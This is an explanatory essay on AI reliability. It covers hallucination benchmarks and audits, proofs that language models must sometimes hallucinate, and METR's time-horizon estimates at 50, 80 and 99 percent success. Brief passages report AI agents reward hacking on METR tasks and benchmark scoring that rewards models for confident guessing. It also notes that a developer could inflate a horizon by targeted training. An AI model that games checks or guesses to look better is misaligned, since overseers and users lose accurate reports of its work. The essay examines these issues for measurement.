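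To compare which of these models would do more to ease the brake on automation, we can use the earlier job, which costs $100 when a person does it and $5 when an AI does it, with a $2,000 loss from an undetected error. We assume that nobody checks the AI's work, that a person does the job whenever the AI abstains, and that the AI is right and wrong as often as on the benchmark. We count partly right answers as abstentions.

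Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12% of jobs and abstains on 9%, so the average cost per job is $5 plus $240 for wrong answers and $9 for abstentions, or $254. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and, say, 60% accuracy is wrong on 1.6% of jobs and abstains on 38.4%, so its average cost is $5 plus $32 for wrong answers and $38 for abstentions, or about $75. The second model does much less of the work, but it is the only one of the two worth using without checking its answers.

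Either model would do better in a real job, where it could look things up and most questions would be easier. Still, the example shows why a model that hallucinates less only because it abstains more can lead to more automation. A firm can hand over the part of the work that the model can do, without paying someone to find out which part that is.

### Summaries and long conversations

Much office work depends less on what a model remembers than on whether it sticks to the documents it is given. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, measures this by having models summarize texts and calculating the share of summaries that contain something the text doesn't support. When Vectara began these measurements in November 2023, the rate was about 3% for GPT-4 and about 27% for a Google chat model. By early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%.

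These were mostly short, simple documents. In November 2025 Vectara switched to a larger and harder collection, which included long technical, legal and medical texts, and hallucination rates jumped. Several of the best reasoning models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%. The increase came from the harder documents, not from the models becoming less faithful. The old test had stopped being informative about the kind of document that firms would most like AI to read for them.

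The comparison also shows that reasoning doesn't help equally with everything. Small, cheap models did better than some leading reasoning models on Vectara's new test, possibly because models that reason at length about a document add inferences that may be sensible but aren't in the text.

HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, tests models in longer conversations, where an early mistake can become an assumption later. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each leading to follow-up questions. Models must cite a source for their factual claims, and graders check whether the source exists and supports the claim.

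Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the best system in the original results, but about 30% of its claims still failed the check, compared with about 60% without search. Most of the errors that remained with search were of a different kind. The model often cited a real document that didn't support its claim. These errors take longer to catch than invented sources because the checker has to read the document. In the break-even sum, search raises p, the success rate, but it may also increase the time needed for checking.

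Opus 4.5 is several generations old, and HalluHard uses questions chosen to be difficult, so the 30% figure can't serve as an estimate for a current model in an ordinary conversation.

### Errors in ordinary use

Developers have the data to measure how often their models make factual errors in ordinary conversations. For GPT-5's system card, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI ran its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on. Another model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. About 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning contained a major error, compared with 22% of those from o3. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 without reasoning and 20.6% for GPT-4o.

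These are shares of all responses, so abstaining doesn't shrink the denominator. The fall from 22% to 4.8% in four months is also much larger than GPT-5's results on memory tests would suggest, probably because of better use of search as well as better calibration. But OpenAI chose the prompts, built the grader and was selling the product, which weakens the evidence. A single response can also contain dozens of claims. If 4.8% of responses have a major error and a report needs twenty such responses, the chance that at least one has a major error is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent.

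Independent audits have found more errors, partly because they ask about harder subjects. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rate about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

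The BBC had run a smaller version of the study about six months earlier. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem had since fallen from 51% to 37%. That is real progress, but much slower than OpenAI's figures suggest. The broadcasters tested the free versions of the assistants, which tend to use weaker models, and answering from memory leads to more errors in news than in most subjects. A model that learned who held an office in 2024 may confidently repeat that name after someone else has been elected.

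By contrast, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots had become more likely to repeat false claims. Every August it tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. It asks about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumes the claim is true, and then as someone who wants help spreading it. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later they repeated it 35% of the time and never declined.

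Some of that increase came from chatbots refusing less often. But among the responses that weren't refusals, the share repeating the falsehood also rose, from 26% to 35%. Search probably explains both the drop in refusals and the rise in that share. A chatbot that can search no longer has to say that an event came after its training, but it may find the false claim on a site that looks like a local newspaper. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assume the falsehood or ask for help spreading it, so 35% isn't the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

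Both audits tested chatbots in mid-2025, and all of them now run on newer models. The audits are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong with search than of how often it goes wrong today.

### What would settle the question

Models are making fewer false statements, across tests with different designs and graders. On hard questions answered from memory, the best models' error rate fell from about a third to 12% or less in a year, even as the questions got harder. But a firm deciding whether to stop checking the models' output needs the error rate for its own work, when the model has access to search and the firm's documents, and no public benchmark measures that.

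A more useful measurement would start with a random sample of real requests from, say, accountants or nurses. An independent group would run every new model on the same sample, with the tools people actually use, and have experts grade the results. The group would report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all requests, and record how much harm each error would have done and whether an ordinary user noticed it. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic use realistic requests and the broadcasters' study uses independent experts, but neither does both.

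The sample would also have to be large. By the earlier rule for clean audits, showing that a model makes a false statement in fewer than one response in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive responses without an error, as many as there are questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million. Long before reaching that number, the graders would have to rely on a theory about how low the rate can go or let another AI do the grading.

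## Can false statements be eliminated?

No test can show that a model will never make a false statement, so some researchers have turned to mathematics. Several have proved that language models must sometimes hallucinate if they answer from memory alone or try to answer every possible question. People often cite these proofs as a reason why AI will always need checking, but firms don't have to use AI in either of these ways.

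### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how truthful a model could be under ideal conditions, where it learns only from true statements about an unchanging world. They considered only arbitrary facts that cannot be worked out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They also assumed that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

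Their remaining premise is that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind appears in real text. Models tend to be calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, because any mismatch makes their predictions worse.

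Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and 200 are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that birthday. By the same logic, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will give birthdays that aren't in the training data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

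A calibrated model therefore has to make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which date is right, so it is wrong 364 times in 365, and about 20% of its birthday statements are false. Apart from some small corrections,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

Kalai and Vempala also described a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the once-seen share, which shows that this floor can't be much higher. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucinations rose roughly in line with that share in controlled simulations. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the model became less calibrated and in some cases hallucinated half as often.

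The result doesn't cover facts that appear repeatedly, such as capital cities, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala think that most references to books and articles also appear more than once, so invented references probably have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store real ones. They reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because developers train models further after pretraining, which can reduce both hallucination and calibration.

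Giving up calibration only helps if the model also stops making statements about things it hasn't seen. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved this under similar assumptions about unseen facts. If 5% of a model's statements give birthdays it hasn't seen, nearly 5% of its statements are wrong, whether or not it is calibrated and however much training data it has. Much of the new work AI is supposed to produce doesn't fit these assumptions. A model that adds up a column of figures for the first time makes a new statement, but it can calculate the correct total.

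### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the argument to all kinds of errors. Their article revises a paper that OpenAI released in 2025. They proved that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are falsehoods, picked at random from E possible ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. Each falsehood that it wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces that falsehood with a probability above 1/E when it writes. These errors are therefore at least twice as common in its writing as on the test. If the model wrongly rejects true statements, it is giving them too little probability. A calibrated model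 has to give the missing probability to other statements that it rejects, and most of those are false. Overall,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − miscalibration − a small correction

So a calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the statements on the test makes errors in about 20% of what it writes.

Better models can remove some of these errors. OpenAI found that DeepSeek-V3 kept miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a DeepSeek reasoning model got the number right by spelling out the word. But a model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning if it never saw the date. If the training data contain a billion birthday statements and 20% of them are about people who appear only once, a calibrated model that answers from memory will get at least about 19% wrong.

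A system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist through further training partly because of how developers score their models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave little. On a test that gives no such credit, a model that doesn't know a stranger's birthday does better to guess, with a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, than to abstain.

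Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining a better strategy than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
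|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0.5 |

In the earlier example of the $100 job, an unchecked error costs $2,000. Compared with abstaining, a right answer saves $100 and a wrong one loses $1,900, so the penalty should be 19 points and the model should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. If an error costs $50,000, the penalty should be 499 points and the threshold 99.8%.

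Because the right penalty varies so much, Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were current in early 2026. They also tested a self-check in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the effect of the self-check when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

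| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with self-check | Wrong with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The self-check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer judging only by accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, a version of the self-check improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero.

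The test also showed how overconfident the models were. When told that a wrong answer would lose them three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the self-check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Some developers have started to change their scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, though this score has the same low threshold as the AA-Omniscience index. OpenAI ranks a wrong answer below no answer in its published rules for its models, but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Google still reported plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it launched Gemini 3. None of this shows how the companies reward models during training, which probably matters more.

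### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, don't assume that models are calibrated. They treat a model as a computer program that gives one answer to every question, and count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

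Suppose we list every possible model and every possible question. We can then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the lists.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
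| Correct answer | no | yes | yes |

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. With more than two possible answers, each model can be wrong about infinitely many. This happens if the correct answer to question 10 differs from all of the first ten models' answers, and likewise for every other question.

This proof uses a set of truths constructed specifically to make the models fail, so it doesn't show that they must also fail on tax rules or court cases. Xu and colleagues do list some real problems that no program can always solve, such as deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, but few accounts departments need a program that solves every case of such a problem.

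The proof also doesn't account for how often people ask each question. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose half of all requests are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3 and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it answers fewer than one request in a million incorrectly.

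Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but their proof is no more practical than the one it answers. Their method memorizes the answer to every question up to a certain length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires even more training examples than that.

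Xu and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions without outside help. That may be good advice, but their theorem only weakly supports it, since the theorem applies equally to any program that has to answer every question. People trust other software with their safety because they give it a narrower job. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model can't hallucinate if it never answers, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that can draw on outside knowledge.

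### What it costs to avoid errors

When a model abstains, a person has to do the work, and some models abstain often. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge across a wide range of subjects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini declined to answer about half of the questions. If an AI leaves half of the $100 jobs to people, the average cost per job can't fall below $55, even if the AI is never wrong.

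The better a model chooses when to abstain, the less useful work it gives up. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, GPT-5 Mini got 16% of questions right and 21% wrong when allowed to abstain. When told always to answer, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. By abstaining, it gave up about six right answers per 100 questions and avoided 56 wrong ones.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) applies established results in logic to the trade-off between avoiding false statements and answering more questions. In some areas of mathematics, a program that always either answers or abstains, and is never wrong, has to abstain on some questions that have answers.

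Retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents, returns less work to people. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a filter could compare its output with the document and remove the mistakes. For example, a law firm's software could reject any citation that isn't in a legal database. That would block invented cases, though the model could still misdescribe a real one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that retrieval has improved accuracy, but not to 100%. Outside checkers can catch more errors, at a cost that varies with the task.

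### Is there a floor that matters economically?

None of these proofs sets a minimum error rate for a system that can abstain and look things up, but they do limit how many questions it can answer. If a fact isn't in the training data or in any source the system can reach, and nobody can work it out, the system has to abstain or guess.

People face the same limit. A payroll clerk who doesn't know a new employee's start date has to ask someone, and an AI agent with access to email can ask too. People keep an advantage only where they can get information that AI can't, for example by inspecting a building or talking to a client who refuses to deal with a machine.

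No one has proven that error rates have a floor, but they may still stop falling. To make only one false statement in a million and still do most of the work, a model would have to recognize nearly all of its mistakes before making them. The models of early 2026 were far from that. Even with the self-check, GPT-5 got 14% of these deliberately hard questions wrong, because on each it gave two wrong answers and judged them consistent. Training may eventually fix this.

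## How long a task agents finish at 50, 80 and 99 percent success

An agent can fail at a job without stating anything false, for example by fixing the wrong bug or giving up halfway. Time horizons reflect these failures too. The best-known horizons are for 50% success, but few firms would give an agent work that it fails at half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Those have to be extrapolated, and the result depends heavily on the curve chosen.

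### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second of work to 30 hours. Each task must be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

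METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths are such estimates. The share is much higher for the longest tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

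Next, an agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes without doing the task as intended, and correct the marks when they find it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, and a 99% rate means 99 successes for every failure, so the other horizons are

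80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

99% horizon = h / 99^(1/b)

At the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failing by about 1.8. This puts b at about 0.87 and the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks would then succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks.

A few tasks can distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the curve below the model's actual results on tasks lasting half an hour to two hours. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests.

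### How fast horizons have grown

When METR released the first version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, the best 50% horizon was about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Recent growth has been faster than that average. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so part of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the measured growth between them faster.

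By May the new set was also too easy, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones that models handled less well, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

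Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. That is the same pace as at the start of 2026, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted hasn't happened yet.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every task equally makes all the horizons too long or too short without changing how fast they grow. But the growth rate could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has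 asked METR for the data to test this.

Extrapolating the trend is riskier. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves that matched the data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon would reach a month in about September 2028. With one simple kind of accelerating growth, it would do so ten months earlier. Another curve, which levels off, almost never reached a month.

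### Has the gap between 50% and 80% widened?

By early 2026, METR's figures seemed to show the 80% horizon falling behind the 50% horizon, which would weaken the case that unreliability is only a temporary brake on automation. The models below are in order of release.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | about 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
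| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's Thomas Kwa gave the 42-minute figure for Opus 4.5 in a reply to Moss, but he wasn't certain it was for that model. The first three rows also use the older task set, so the table is only a rough guide to the trend.

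If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon really had risen from five to 11, the 99% horizon would be much shorter for a given 50% horizon. In METR's formula, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon is the 50/80 ratio raised to the power 3.3, so five becomes about 207 and 11 becomes about 2,800. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be three and a half minutes with a 50/80 ratio of five, and 15 seconds with a ratio of 11.

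In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry gave several reasons to doubt the higher ratio. One is that METR's task lengths are noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Suppose METR lists a six-hour task as taking 30 minutes. Agents tend to fail it, which makes them look unreliable at half-hour tasks and lowers their 80% horizons. The tasks METR lists as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths it has overestimated. When a strong agent completes them, its 50% horizon comes out too long.

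Barry's best guess was that correcting for noise would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.6, those corrections give horizons of about 8.4 and 1.3 hours, and lower the ratio between them from 11 to about 6.4. But Barry couldn't rule out that the 50% horizon needed no correction, or that it needed a 60% cut.

Occasional failures at very easy tasks also distort the ratio. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve overall. Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the results strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the ratio dropped to a little over four.

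Failures on easy tasks do make AI unreliable, but they are a different problem from an 80% horizon that lags behind. If an agent fails once in 200 attempts however short the task is, developers need to find out why, and longer horizons won't necessarily fix the cause.

Until March 2026, a setting in METR's software also made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowered 80% horizons generally. Correcting it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error therefore accounted for part of the widening gap that people were debating in February.

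Small samples add more noise. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of that drop comes from five tasks on optimizing AI systems, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is good at optimization generally.

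The best evidence on the ratio comes from prediction tests. Barry removed one group of similar tasks at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest and checked how well each predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian got a similar result with 26 models. The shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures, including those that focus on success rates near 80%.

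With a shared slope, the ratio between horizons at two success rates is the same for every model. The different ratios in the table are then mostly noise, since fitting a separate slope to each model makes predictions worse. The slope could still be drifting slowly. A more direct test would let it change steadily with release date, which adds one parameter instead of one per model. For now, the apparent doubling of the gap is probably mostly an artefact, but the gap could still have widened modestly.

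Moss raised a bigger objection, arguing that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 0.8 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. If an agent succeeds at 95% of typical half-hour tasks, for example, its chance of success can be at most five percentage points higher on an unusually easy one, but it can drop by most of the 95 points on an unusually hard one.

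Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already takes this into account, because METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only tasks of typical difficulty, but kept the lower estimates. Barry had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for the leading models about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had treated errors in the experts' estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty. The two statisticians used much the same data, but their estimates differed roughly twentyfold, and Moss conceded that results at 80% depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

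Extrapolated 80% horizons can be even less reliable. Naam compares companies' internal results with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, a figure converted from scores on a broader index of AI capability into METR's units. That is almost the same as the longest 50% horizon in METR's November update. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours if the usual ratio of five between the two still applies, or about two and a half hours if the ratio is 11.

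### Three ways to extrapolate to 99%

Ord's original model assumed a constant hazard rate. With a 50% horizon of h,

success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

This equals 0.99 when t/h is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, which gives the earlier ratio of 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours therefore has a 99% horizon of 600/69, or about 8.7, minutes.

The analysis by Hamilton that changed Ord's mind used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival. This curve adds one number, k, that lets the hazard rate change:

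success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model Hamilton examined had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and k had barely changed as models improved. With k at 0.6, 99% success requires (t/h)^0.6 to equal 0.0145, so t/h is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or about 1/1,160. The ten-hour agent's 99% horizon shrinks to 31 seconds.

With the 50% horizon fixed at ten hours, a falling hazard makes an agent less reliable at short tasks. An agent that fails less often late in a task must fail more often early on to keep the same horizon, and a short task consists entirely of the early part. Zhao objects that such curves can't reveal how the hazard changes within a task. That matters less here, because someone deciding whether to delegate a three-minute task needs to know how often agents fail at three-minute tasks, whatever the cause.

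METR uses the logistic curve above, which statisticians call log-logistic because it uses the logarithm of task length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rationale for this curve by treating task length much like the chess rating of an opponent the agent has to beat. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks 1/99 as long as its 50% horizon. METR's data suggest a slightly shallower curve. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then b is ln(4)/ln(5), or 0.86, and the 99% horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. For the ten-hour agent, that is 2.9 minutes.

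All three curves agree that this agent has even odds on a ten-hour task. They disagree about nearly everything else.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, fivefold gap at 80% | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |

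Constant hazard looks like the weakest of the three curves, and it also fits very long tasks poorly. Cotra notes that agents have completed, though not perfectly, some well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a C compiler. For an agent with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, constant hazard gives a 160-hour project about a one in 10,000 chance of success, compared with 4% for the Weibull curve and 10% for the log-logistic curve. The completed projects aren't a fair sample, because people chose them partly for how well they suited AI, but they are still hard to reconcile with odds of one in 10,000.

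Choosing between the other two curves, the log-logistic and the Weibull, is harder because they nearly coincide wherever METR has plenty of data. The log-logistic fits slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how tasks fail, but thinks the main lesson is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The Weibull's 99% horizon is about a sixth as long as the log-logistic's with the typical values in the table, but a twentieth as long in Ord's estimate. Lowering k from 0.6 to 0.5 would be enough to explain the difference, so these figures are sensitive to small changes in k.

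The human results are another reason not to take the Weibull's extreme values literally. Hamilton's k for people is about 0.37, so people do better than agents on tasks much longer than their 50% horizon and worse on much shorter ones. The same formula gives a person who succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds. People do slip up on trivial tasks, but that horizon is so short that the curve probably doesn't hold at this extreme.

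### How long the delay would last

The table shows how long it would take the best agents to succeed 99% of the time at 27-hour tasks, which they now complete about half the time. It assumes that the number of doublings between the curves' 50% and 99% horizons stays fixed, so the wait is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

| Curve | 50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Arrival |
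|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | autumn 2028 |
| Log-logistic | 207 | 7.7 | 28 months | spring 2029 |
| Weibull | 1,160 | 10.2 | 37 months | around the start of 2030 |

The curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 17, but the resulting estimates of the wait differ by only 15 months, because exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. If the trend holds steady, unreliability delays automation of tasks like METR's by two to three years on any of the curves. That delay matters to someone who expects a transformed economy in 2027, but it might not matter to someone deciding whether to train as an accountant.

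Agents would reach 99% success sooner on shorter tasks. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, today's 99% horizon would be about 23 minutes under constant hazard, eight minutes on the log-logistic curve and 84 seconds on the Weibull. Agents would reach 99% on half-hour tasks in about one, seven or 16 months, respectively.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 99% horizon might rise slowly to two minutes and then jump to half an hour. This wouldn't much change the 28-month estimate, because in their simpler model tasks of every length need the same gain in ability to go from 50% to 99% success. But difficulty could also level off or rise sharply beyond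 30 hours, where nobody had data when they wrote.

The wait is longer if the gap between the horizons widens. If the 50% horizon is 11 times the 80% horizon, as it seemed to be for Opus 4.6, the wait under the log-logistic curve is 41 months instead of 28, even if the ratio then stays at 11. If the 99% horizon doubled only every seven months, as the 50% horizon did before 2025, the wait would be between three and a half and six years, depending on the curve.

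A minimum rate of careless mistakes would be worse. In one of Barry's alternative models, no agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time, even on the easiest tasks. Barry based this loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that ceiling, the ten-hour agent's 99% horizon on the log-logistic curve falls from 2.9 minutes to 1.3. With a ceiling just below 99%, the agent has no 99% horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed that often. Longer 50% horizons would then not make agents reliable enough for work that needs 99% success. Agents would have to make fewer mistakes or catch them, as organizations already do with their employees' mistakes.

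### What it would take to measure 99% success

METR gives practical reasons for not reporting 99% horizons. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. The results would also depend more on METR's choice of method and on faulty tasks. If a broken scoring program made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

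METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but going from 80% to 99% success means cutting failures by a factor of 20, compared with 2.5 for going from 50% to 80%. A rare kind of failure that barely affects the 80% horizon could account for most failures at 99%. For instance, if an agent misreads its instructions once in 50 tasks, misreadings are a tenth of its failures at 80% success, but they alone would keep it from ever reaching 99%.

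A test of moderate size could distinguish between the curves. Suppose METR gave an agent with a ten-hour horizon 1,000 different three-minute tasks. Constant hazard predicts three or four failures, the log-logistic curve about ten and the Weibull about 28. Repeating 100 tasks ten times each would tell us less, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out the same way. Timing four people on every task would take only about 200 hours of their work. Keeping out faulty tasks would be harder, and ten of them would be enough to make an agent with a constant hazard look much like one on METR's curve.

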